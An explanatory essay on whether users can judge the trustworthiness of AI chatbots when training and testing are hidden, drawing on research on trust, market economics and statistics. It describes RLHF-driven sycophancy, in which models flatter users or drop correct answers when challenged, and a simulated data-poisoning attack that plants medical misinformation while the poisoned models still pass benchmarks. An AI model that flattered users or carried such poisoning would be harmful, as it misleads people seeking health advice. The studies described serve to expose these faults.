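# Whether users can tell trustworthy AI models from untrustworthy ones when training and testing are hidden

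## What users see of an AI model and what stays hidden

A large language model is a computer program that a developer has trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models. People use them to draft letters and plan holidays, and also to ask about health, money and law, where acting on a wrong answer can do serious harm. Users can try competing chatbots from several companies, but they mostly cannot inspect how a company trained its model or tested it before release. Whether they can still tell trustworthy models from untrustworthy ones depends partly on how they judge the models and partly on what evidence reaches them.

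Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks two chatbots whether she can add an over-the-counter painkiller. One answer is a plain yes, and the other is advice to ask a pharmacist first.

### What the user can see

A user can see each product's name and price, the look of the page, and the replies, including their tone and any links to sources. If she searches further, she may find a score on a public test or a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and limits. A cue is anything a user can observe and take as a sign that a model is trustworthy. A cue is warranted if it is present when the model is trustworthy and absent when it is not.

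Many prominent cues are unrelated to the underlying model. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) warn that such cues can still shape people's trust, and their main example is visual design. They cite an earlier survey in which 2,500 web users mentioned "design look" more often than any other feature when judging a site. The ranking may not carry over to chatbots, but a bad model can also have an attractive interface.

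The same screen gives different people different evidence. Liao and Sundar describe an imaginary symptom-checking app used by a patient who knows little about medicine or AI and by the patient's doctor. The doctor can judge a suggested diagnosis on its content, but the patient mostly has to rely on other signs.

### How a developer makes a model

None of these cues shows her the training pipeline, meaning the data, steps and human or automated feedback a developer uses to produce a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pipeline of at least three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment.

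In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict a huge body of text, much of it from the open web. The content of that text can bias the model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. The share can be far higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. When Waight and colleagues gave an open model extra training on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators,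 working blind, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The commercial models' training data are not public, so the link to state media is inferred from the open model, though the inference is reasonable. A user who chats in only one language would not see the difference.

Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it on a smaller, chosen set of requests paired with suitable responses. The quality of these examples matters a great deal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical assistant fine-tuned by its developer on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. Its advice would probably sound compelling but be unsafe, and users could not tell from the wording of a single reply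 that the assistant had been trained on the forum.

The developer then trains the model on feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a "reward model" that predicts which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward. One trait that researchers have linked to this stage is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mechanism formally. In their idealised account, feedback training changes the probability of each possible answer y to a prompt x as follows:

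P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the learned reward, β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher exponential weight, on average, than correcting ones. In this account, feedback amplifies a tendency the model already has. Suppose endorsing answers earn a reward of 1, correcting answers earn 0 and β is 1. If a model endorses a certain false belief in 30% of its answers before this training, the share rises to about 54%. If it starts at 1%, the share rises to just under 3%.

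Researchers dispute how much preference training increases sycophancy in practice. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after every stage of training in three small open models, using three different tests. The fine-tuned versions already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy found after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also suggests a limited effect, finding that human ratings favour agreement only in some cases, and often where agreement is appropriate. These results can still fit the formula, which allows feedback to increase or reduce sycophancy depending on what the raters reward. With automated feedback, a developer's choice of "teacher" model, which generates the preference data, can make the trained model more likely to give way when a user objects,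 according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

For the woman with the painkiller, where the trait came from matters less than the fact that she cannot see it. It may never appear if she asks a neutral question, but if she says first that she is sure the combination is fine, the model may agree with her in a way that looks like independent confirmation. Outsiders could not repeat Yang and colleagues' work on a typical commercial model, because the study required intermediate versions of the model and most of the training data as well as the finished product.

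### What can change after training

A company that deploys a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's message and that the user normally does not see. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, explain that these instructions take precedence over the user's own and that most developers keep them confidential. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" to which the model's original provider, the business that builds a product on it and the user all contribute without seeing all of one another's instructions. For example, a pharmacy chain could tell its chatbot to recommend the chain's own brand of painkiller. The customer would see the recommendation and might well attribute it to the model's medical knowledge.

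Some companies publish their system prompts. This helps, but a prompt is an imperfect guide to how a model will behave. *Prompt Governance?* reviews 287 papers and finds contradictory claims about how reliably system prompts control behaviour.

Prompts are also easy to edit. In July 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, repeatedly changed the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function within one week, removing and then restoring permission for politically incorrect claims. *Who Controls the Conversation?* documents these changes from the company's public record of edits. Developers can update the model itself too. Gabriel and colleagues note that people who know an older version may underestimate what an updated one can do, including things they might not want, such as persuading them more effectively or starting a payment on their behalf. Even a user who tested a chatbot carefully in spring may be using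 one with a different prompt or model by autumn, which those tests did not cover.

### How a developer tests a model

Developers test a model before releasing it, and outsiders may test it too. These tests, together with the choices of tasks, settings and scoring behind each result, make up the evaluation pipeline. Users see at most a percentage score. One choice they don't see is the harness, the software and settings used to run the model on a test. A harness may let the model search the web or attempt each question five times, and the same model will usually score lower with one attempt and no tools.

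The choice of task can matter just as much. Yang and colleagues tested the finished version of SmolLM3, one of their three open models, for sycophancy in three ways. It scored 42.6% on abandoning correct answers when the user objects, 74.5% on flattery in personal advice and 91.7% on echoing the user's opinions. A developer could truthfully publish any one of these figures, and readers would get a very different impression of the model depending on which it chose.

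Tests can also miss a fault. In a simulated attack, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical AI. Checking the models' output against a structured database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Two models can therefore score equally well on a published test but differ in how safe their advice is. The experiment does not show that any chatbot on sale has been corrupted in this way.

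### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which people confuse in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, a user's expectation that a model will do what the user counts on it to do. Reliance is a decision or an act, such as taking a painkiller on a chatbot's advice. A model is trustworthy if it has the competence and aims its user counts on, whether or not anyone trusts it.

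Trust and reliance do not always match. The woman may trust a chatbot and still ring the pharmacist, or distrust it and follow its advice because every pharmacy is shut. Visser and colleagues call it overtrust when people rely on a system where they should not, and disuse when they do not rely on it where they should. A general rise in trust reduces disuse but does not help people spot bad answers.

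Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it, because it has no motives or commitments to betray. Gabriel and colleagues review this objection but still use "trust" in the wider sense, partly because people may trust a system indirectly, by trusting those who designed or checked it. The objection is still useful because it draws attention to the people behind the product.

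Gabriel and colleagues distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for the task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. Their example is an assistant that books holidays perfectly well but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Researchers can measure the two beliefs separately. The questionnaire in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), for instance, has separate items on whether an assistant has the user's best interests in mind, is honest and has the expertise it needs. Incompetence and misalignment are harder to separate in the models themselves. Gabriel and colleagues class the assistant trained on Reddit posts as misaligned, but a patient could just as fairly call it incompetent, and she could not tell which it was from a bad answer alone.

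Confidence in a developer is only indirect evidence that its model can be trusted. A conscientious company can release a model with a fault it failed to find, and a company with aims its customers would dislike can release a very capable one. Gabriel and colleagues add that users also have difficulty judging the company, because they cannot easily find out what it trained the model to optimise for or which safety checks it carried out.

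Relying on a model's output is justified when the user's reasons for acting on it, or the arrangements under which they act, depend on the model being trustworthy. If the woman picks the better chatbot because she likes its colours, she is lucky. If she picks it because a competent body has tested both on questions about drug interactions and would have withheld approval from a bad one, her choice depends on the model's quality even though she has never seen the training data. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests for when trust is justified.

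### Three questions and the evidence on them

Users distinguish between models if they rate one as more reliable than another, choose it more often or follow its advice more readily. They might still distinguish incorrectly, for example by consistently preferring the more flattering of two models even though it is less trustworthy. A user can also choose correctly without justification, as the woman who went by the colours did. If she had instead followed a careful tester whose verdicts are usually right, her choice could have been justified but wrong, because the tester might be mistaken about this model.

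Different kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and an answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Surveys show which models people trust and the reasons they give. This is evidence that people distinguish between models, but without an independent measure of the models, a survey cannot show that they do so correctly. Controlled experiments can show this, because the researcher sets how honest or accurate each model is and then observes what people do, usually in a short session with a task whose right answer the researcher knows. The record of released models, including their test scores, unannounced changes and incidents, shows how closely the signs available to the public have matched the models' later behavior.

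Judging whether users' reliance on a model is justified requires other sources. Philosophical and economic theories describe what would count as a good reason to rely on a model and when a seller has an incentive to provide one. Studies of disclosure, meaning the information developers publish about training, testing or use, show how much of it users could find if they looked. An outside auditor may be allowed to examine data and run tests that customers cannot, but users then need to know which auditors to believe.

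## When trusting one model over another is justified

A user who picks the better of two chatbots because they like its colours has chosen well by luck. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to specify what would justify such a choice. They disagree about how much of the justification users must provide themselves and how much they can get from other people.

### A causal test

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes that trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if the model got better or worse and everything else stayed the same. If so, the trust is warranted; otherwise it is unwarranted.

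Whether trust is justified depends on what the user is counting on the model for, which Jacovi and colleagues call a "contract". A model may be able to fulfil one contract but not another. They describe a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is more accurate on some kinds of cases. For example, a credit-scoring model might be more accurate for certain groups of applicants, and a loan officer who knows which groups has reason to trust it for them. Someone comparing two chatbots therefore has to ask which is better for their particular question.

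Even a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust. Suppose the first chatbot the woman asked about her painkiller has a polished page and also gives better medical answers, because its developer had more money to spend on both. She trusts it because of the page. She would trust a worse model just as much if the company put it behind the same page, so her trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a real case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

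If richer developers tend to make better models, a polished page is evidence of quality, and a person who goes by looks will do better than one who chooses at random. But this works only as long as money and quality stay linked, and a developer with a poor model can copy a good-looking page cheaply.

The definition is also incomplete because it requires only that some change in the model would change the trust. Almost anyone would lose trust in a chatbot that began to produce gibberish, but few would notice if its advice on drug interactions became slightly worse. The definition also doesn't require trust to rise when a model improves. If a developer improved a model by making it more willing to correct its users, some of them might trust it less.

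Jacovi and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust, then change the model's real quality, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of the original trust was warranted. Participants must also have something to lose. Of seven text tasks common in research on explaining AI, Jacovi and colleagues judged only two or three to be both laborious and risky enough for questions about trust to be very meaningful.

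Distrust can also be warranted, if a model's real failings cause it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, argue that researchers have neglected distrust. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that answers to a widely used questionnaire fitted separate scales for trust and distrust better than a single scale. To choose well between two chatbots, a user may need to distrust the bad one as well as trust the good one.

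### Cues that depend on the model

Users cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so their trust can depend on it only through cues. Liao and Sundar set three conditions for a warranted cue. The developer must use it truthfully. It must reflect the model's ability, the intentions behind the model or how the model works. And it must lead its intended users to the right judgement, so that their trust rises and falls with the model's quality. This last condition also specifies the direction of the relationship between trust and trustworthiness, which the causal test does not.

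A polished interface does not meet the second condition. Developers cannot simply remove such cues, because a clear page serves other purposes, but Liao and Sundar suggest making them less prominent while users form their first impressions. They also suggest telling users that the design comes from a template.

A truthful and relevant cue can still mislead, because people often judge by rules of thumb. Some assume a model is capable because it gives an explanation, without reading the explanation. Others assume a model is capable because it agrees with them. Liao and Sundar consider this second rule acceptable for people who know the subject but risky for novices. It would be risky for experts too if the model were sycophantic.

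Other cues come from outside the model. Liao and Sundar's examples include reviews by other users, records of audits and evidence of regulatory oversight. Approval from a competent testing body is another such cue, and when a user relies on it, their trust depends indirectly on the model's quality.

Jacovi and colleagues call this "extrinsic" trust, which they see as trust in the evaluation. It requires test questions that resemble the ones users will ask, and a test that a model can pass only if it has the ability being tested. The second requirement is hard to meet. For example, Alber and colleagues' corrupted models would have qualified for a certificate based on the usual medical benchmarks, as would the clean ones.

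Liao and Sundar also want the industry to favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation or certification by an established board, because these are harder for the developer of a poor model to fake. They acknowledge that the expense could push out smaller companies.

### Goldman's novice and the five kinds of evidence

Choosing between two chatbots resembles an old problem about human experts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no confident opinion of her own. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts by others, their interests and biases, and their track records. He wrote the list for human experts, and the evidence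 changes when the expert is a model.

A novice usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman suggests that she can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages to, she has some reason to think the first knows more. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign because coaching can produce them, and he notes Scott Brewer's warning that manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Developers similarly train chatbots towards answers that people prefer, and chatbots mostly write fluently whatever their quality. The woman could paste each chatbot's answer into the other and ask for objections. This might reveal a risk that one had missed, but some models abandon correct answers when a user objects, so backing down is not a reliable sign of error. She would do better to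 check claims she can verify herself, such as whether a linked medicine leaflet contains the warning.

Agreement is easier to obtain from models than from people. Anyone can put the same question to five chatbots in a few minutes. Goldman shows with probability theory why the number of voices can mean very little. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second source endorsing it. After hearing both, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

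[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor measures how strongly the first source's claim counts as evidence. The second measures how much the other source's agreement adds, which depends on whether that source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is as reliable as the guru, but he is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence.

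For example, suppose the woman thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of two models endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. If one model endorses the claim, her probability that it is true should rise to 80%. If the second model also endorses it, and the models err independently, her probability should rise to about 94%. If the second model always repeats the first, her probability should stay at 80%. If the second agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, her probability should rise only to about 86%.

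Models trained on similar data are probably neither fully independent of one another nor fully dependent. Much of their training text comes from the same web, and an error that is common there could lead several of them to the same wrong answer. Some developers also use one model to generate feedback for training another, and two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. Goldman makes a similar point about human experts, who may never have influenced each other but have learned from the same person. How often models share errors has to be measured, and a user who sees only brand names cannot estimate it. A sycophantic model can also repeat the user's own view back to her, in which case its agreement gives her no additional evidence.

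The third kind of evidence, appraisal by others, includes academic degrees and professional licences. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, because the people who award them have concluded that the candidate knows the basic facts and methods of the field. For a model, the nearest equivalents are test scores, expert reviews and certificates. These can go out of date faster than a doctor's degree, because the doctor will mostly know the same things next week, while a company can replace a model or rewrite its system prompt the day after an appraisal. The novice must also decide which appraisers to believe, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that this is a matter of trust between people, which can't be settled by facts about the model.

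Goldman considers evidence of an expert's interests relatively easy for a novice to find. As an example of how much interests can matter, he cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs by source of funding. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. With a chatbot, the interests that matter are those of the companies that built and deployed it, and a confidential system prompt can hide them.

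Comparing competitors will not expose a bias they share. For example, all of them may gain when users enjoy the conversation and come back, so all may have some reason to tolerate flattery. Goldman has the same worry about whole disciplines. Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* asks what novices can do if every expert may be biased, or if novices cannot tell which experts are, and suggests that this may be our usual situation.

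Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check them without being experts, because a question that is beyond a novice at one time can be easy at another. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell when it is running again. Since there are many wrong ways to repair a machine, repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

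This carries over well to a chatbot that helps with repairs or computer code, but badly to the painkiller. If the woman takes it and feels fine, she has learned little about whether the advice was safe, because the harm might be rare or slow to appear. Updates also interrupt a model's track record. Goldman thinks it plausible to extend trust from proven human experts to people they have trained, but it is less clear how far one model's good record supports trust in the same developer's next model.

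Goldman calls his results "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but argues for giving up the problem altogether.

### Whether a reliable source is enough

All of this may seem to ask too much. People learn from reliable sources all the time without examining them. They read the temperature from a thermometer without knowing who calibrated it, and children learn a great deal from their parents without considering their credentials. If a model is reliable, someone who believes it will mostly end up with true beliefs, so on this view she needs no opinion about its training data.

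Several philosophers defend related positions, not all of which rest on reliability. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whose views Goldman discusses, hold that a person may accept what a speaker asserts, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable, unless there is a reason not to. John Hardwig holds that a layperson's reliance on experts is blind but can still give her knowledge. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue that people are entitled by default to trust others to do what the norms in force require of them.

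Default trust doesn't help a novice choose between two sources that contradict each other. Goldman points out that she may start out entitled to believe either one, but not both. She can also lose her entitlement to default trust when she learns more about a single source. In one of Goldman's examples, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. A patient would make a similar discovery if she learned about the Reddit forum behind her medical chatbot.

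These replies do not apply to someone who uses one good model, encounters no contradiction and discovers nothing alarming. An example from an earlier paper, *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976), does. Henry is driving through the countryside, pointing out what he sees to his son. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and he correctly identifies a barn. But the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to have looked at a real barn, but he would also have called a fake in the same place a barn. Once they hear about the fakes, most people no longer want to say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

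Goldman concludes that being right by a normally good method is not enough for knowledge. Henry must also be able to distinguish his actual situation from relevant alternatives in which he would be wrong. This refines the idea that knowledge comes from reliable processes, because Goldman counts a process as reliable only if it would also work in those alternatives. A user who happens to consult a good model is in Henry's position if many bad models would have given her equally confident prose and an equally pleasant page.

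The barn example is a problem for users only if they cannot tell good models from bad ones and bad models are common enough to count as a relevant alternative. Goldman says that Henry's evidence is the same whether or not there are fakes in the district, so Henry may have lost knowledge without having been careless. The example also doesn't require users to inspect anything. In another of Goldman's cases, Sam regularly distinguishes Judy from her identical twin, Trudy, without necessarily knowing which features he goes by, which is enough for him to know he has met Judy. Similarly, a user who could regularly tell good models from bad ones by their answers would not have to know how anyone had trained them.

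### When institutions keep bad models rare

The second of these conditions invites a reply. If someone removed the fake barns, Henry would know a barn when he saw one, even with the same eyesight. The woman with high blood pressure could not tell her tablets from well-made counterfeits, but in a country with effective regulation she has little need to, because manufacturers, inspectors and pharmacists keep bad medicines off the shelves. Competent institutions could keep untrustworthy AI models away from users in the same way. Simion and Willard-Kyle's default entitlement would also look more secure if an institution enforced the norm it rests on.

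Jacovi and colleagues' causal test seems to count against this arrangement. If a bad model slipped through, the woman would trust it as much as a good one, so her trust in the particular model is unwarranted. But her reliance on it can still be justified if a regulator would have kept the model off the market had it been bad. She could not have relied on it then, so her reliance depends on the model's quality even though her trust does not.

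Whether the rejoinder succeeds, and how far, depends on which alternatives count as relevant. Goldman asks whether fake barns would matter to Henry if there were some in Sweden but none in his district, and he leaves the question open. Distance seems to make the Swedish barns irrelevant, but it protects chatbot users less, since a model that one country has refused to approve may still be available to people there on a foreign website.

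The comparison with medicines is also weaker than it looks, because a tablet has a fixed composition and a short list of approved uses, while a chatbot will answer questions on almost anything and its developer can change it after approval. For example, if an institution had tested a model only on drug interactions, users would have no grounds for relying on it for tax advice.

Gabriel and colleagues argue that trust in AI assistants and their developers will be appropriate only with measures at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the company and governance by third parties. It would take empirical evidence, rather than philosophical argument, to show whether today's outside checks on AI models are strong enough to play the part that regulators play for medicines.

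### Information that people can assess

Institutions still have to tell the public at least which models they have approved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that publishing information does not by itself give people good reasons for trust. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she says that the difficulty is to align trust with trustworthiness, and that this takes judgement. The REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study of her influence on public life, quotes her as saying that, to judge this, people must be able to grasp the relevant evidence and get some sense of how competent, honest and reliable others are in the matter at hand.

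Complete disclosure can still fail to inform people. O'Neill (2004), in *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research*, asks whether duties of transparency are only duties to disclose, which overlook the need for genuine communication. A hospital can give a patient a long consent form that she does not understand, and a developer can publish a system card full of test scores that mean nothing to someone with a question about a painkiller. That person would learn more from being told plainly how often the model missed dangerous drug interactions, and how often pharmacists miss them.

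O'Neill also thinks that transparency can make information worse. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* quotes her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, where she says that head teachers and employers who know the public will read what they write may produce bland reports and references that reveal very little. An AI developer that expects journalists, competitors and lawyers to read its system card has similar reasons to be cautious.

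O'Neill's requirement would be too strict if it meant that every user had to understand every test. A pharmacist or a consumer organisation could study the technical results and give the woman a recommendation she can use. But she has to be able to assess the recommendation too. She would need to know who made it, whether they had a stake in the product, and whether they had tested the current version of the chatbot on questions like hers.

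## How much a user's own experience and a developer's signals can show

A user without a recommendation she can assess can still judge a model by her own experience and by what the developer does to show that the model is good. Simple statistics show how much she can conclude from her experience, and economists have worked out when a seller's signals are worth believing.

### What a run of good answers shows

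Suppose the woman with high blood pressure has had 300 conversations with a chatbot and never caught it giving bad advice. She might conclude that it never does. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons against the same mistake, at a time when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, its true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, which is a good approximation for n above 30.

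It follows from a short calculation. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 conversations the bound is 1%, so the woman's clean record is still compatible with bad advice in one conversation in a hundred. That rate may be acceptable in a holiday planner but not in a source of advice on combining medicines. She would need 3,000 clean conversations to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

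The bound applies only to the kinds of conversation she has had. If 280 of the 300 were about recipes and 20 were about health, an exact calculation from the 20 clean health conversations gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate for health.

She may also have missed some failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If she recognises only one failure in five, her 300 apparently clean conversations put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of failures she would recognise, so the true failure rate could be as high as 5%.

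Comparing two models takes far more data. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group to tell two proportions apart:

n = [1.960 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and m is their average. The value 1.960 corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives

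n = (0.3369 + 0.1446)² / 0.0001 ≈ 2,320

The woman would have to use each model about 2,300 times, which would take nearly eight months at ten conversations a day with each. If she recognised only one failure in five, she would be comparing rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. Telling those apart would take about 11,700 uses of each model, or more than three years at the same pace.

Large differences take far fewer uses to detect. By the same formula, a user needs about 75 uses of each model to tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, provided they recognise every failure. Experience can therefore expose a model that is plainly bad at something its user can check, but it is a poor way to choose between two fairly good models.

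These calculations also assume that the model stays the same. After an update, the count starts again unless the user has reason to think the new version behaves like the old one. Forty clean conversations with the new version give a bound of 7.5%, even if the user had 300 clean conversations with the old one.

Some faults may never appear in a user's sample. For example, a model might give dangerous advice whenever someone mentions a particular pair of medicines, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. Over 300 conversations, the woman has about a 3% chance of encountering the fault. Her 1% bound would still be correct as an average over all her conversations, but it would not help her if her doctor prescribed both medicines, because the model would fail every time she asked about the pair.

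### When a cue is evidence

The 3/n rule ignores everything else the user knows, including cues such as a published safety report or a test result. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is trustworthy (T) once she has seen a cue (C):

P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) / [P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose that half of 200 models are trustworthy, and that 90% of the trustworthy ones and 80% of the others come with a safety report. Then 170 models have a report and 90 of those are trustworthy, so seeing a report raises the probability that a model is trustworthy from 50% to only 53%. Suppose also that 90% of the trustworthy models pass a certain test but only 20% of the others do. Then 110 models pass and 90 of those are trustworthy, so a pass raises the probability from 50% to 82%.

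A cue is evidence of trustworthiness only if it is more common among trustworthy models than among the rest. A cue that every developer displays therefore provides no evidence, however impressive it looks. When most developers display a cue, its absence can be more informative than its presence. In the example, only 30 models lack a report, and 10 of them are trustworthy, so learning that a developer has published no report lowers the probability that its model is trustworthy from 50% to 33%.

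How much a cue should change a user's trust in a model also depends on how common trustworthy models are. If only one model in ten were trustworthy, a model that passed the same test would still have only a 33% chance of being trustworthy.

Weak cues add up only if they are independent, as with agreement between models. Ten independent cues as weak as the safety report would together raise the probability from 50% to about 76%. But one communications department may produce the report, the reassuring safety page and the list of principles, in which case someone who has seen one learns little from the others.

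Users rarely know how common a cue is among good and bad models, and the proportions change if developers with poor models copy it.

### Markets with hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can stop entirely when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example is used cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. If everyone could see the quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so they refuse to pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars then stop selling.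 At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no one trades.

Akerlof concludes that the harm done by dishonest sellers includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that those sellers drive away.

The market for chatbots has not disappeared. A developer can sell the same model to any number of people, so it has less reason than a car owner to withdraw a good product when buyers undervalue it. Hidden quality is more likely to affect how much the developer invests. If customers cannot see the results of costly tests on drug interactions, a developer that pays for them gains no extra customers, and a competitor can save money by skipping them. Akerlof similarly argues that when buyers judge quality by an average, all sellers share most of the reward for one seller's good quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) recreates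 a lemons market for AI systems in an experiment.

Sellers in Akerlof's car market know the quality of what they are selling, but AI developers can be unaware of faults in their own models, which makes a market collapse less likely. Akerlof notes that trade continues normally if buyers and sellers have the same information about each car, even if it is imperfect. But if neither developers nor users know which models are better, sales could stay high while users choose more or less at random.

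### When buyers never find out

Akerlof's buyers can at least judge their cars after owning them for a while. Economists, following Phillip Nelson, classify goods by when buyers can judge them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before they buy, and experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers still worry after paying, because they may have paid for work that the expert never did or that they did not need.

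The same chatbot can belong to all three classes. Its layout is a search good, the code it writes is largely an experience good, and its advice about the painkiller is a credence good.

Even the identity of the model can be a credence quality. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company selling access to a named model could secretly run a cheaper one, which customers would find hard to detect from the replies. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that the cheaper model's answers may look just as plausible on simple tasks. A customer may therefore notice nothing until she asks something difficult.

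*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models. The study compared three of these services with the official versions of eight models, using a "fingerprint" test that identifies a model from the pattern of its replies. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Failing the test does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, and the three services may not be typical, but customers asking medical questions would have received much worse answers than through the official service.

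### What makes a signal believable

A developer with a good model would like to prove it, but saying so is not enough, because a developer with a bad model can make the same claim. The economist Michael Spence studied this problem in 1973 with job applicants, who know more about their own ability than employers do. A signal separates good sellers from bad ones if sending it pays for the good ones and does not pay for the bad ones. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the idea to AI. If g is what a seller gains when buyers take it for a good one, the condition is

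cost to a good seller ≤ g < cost to a bad seller

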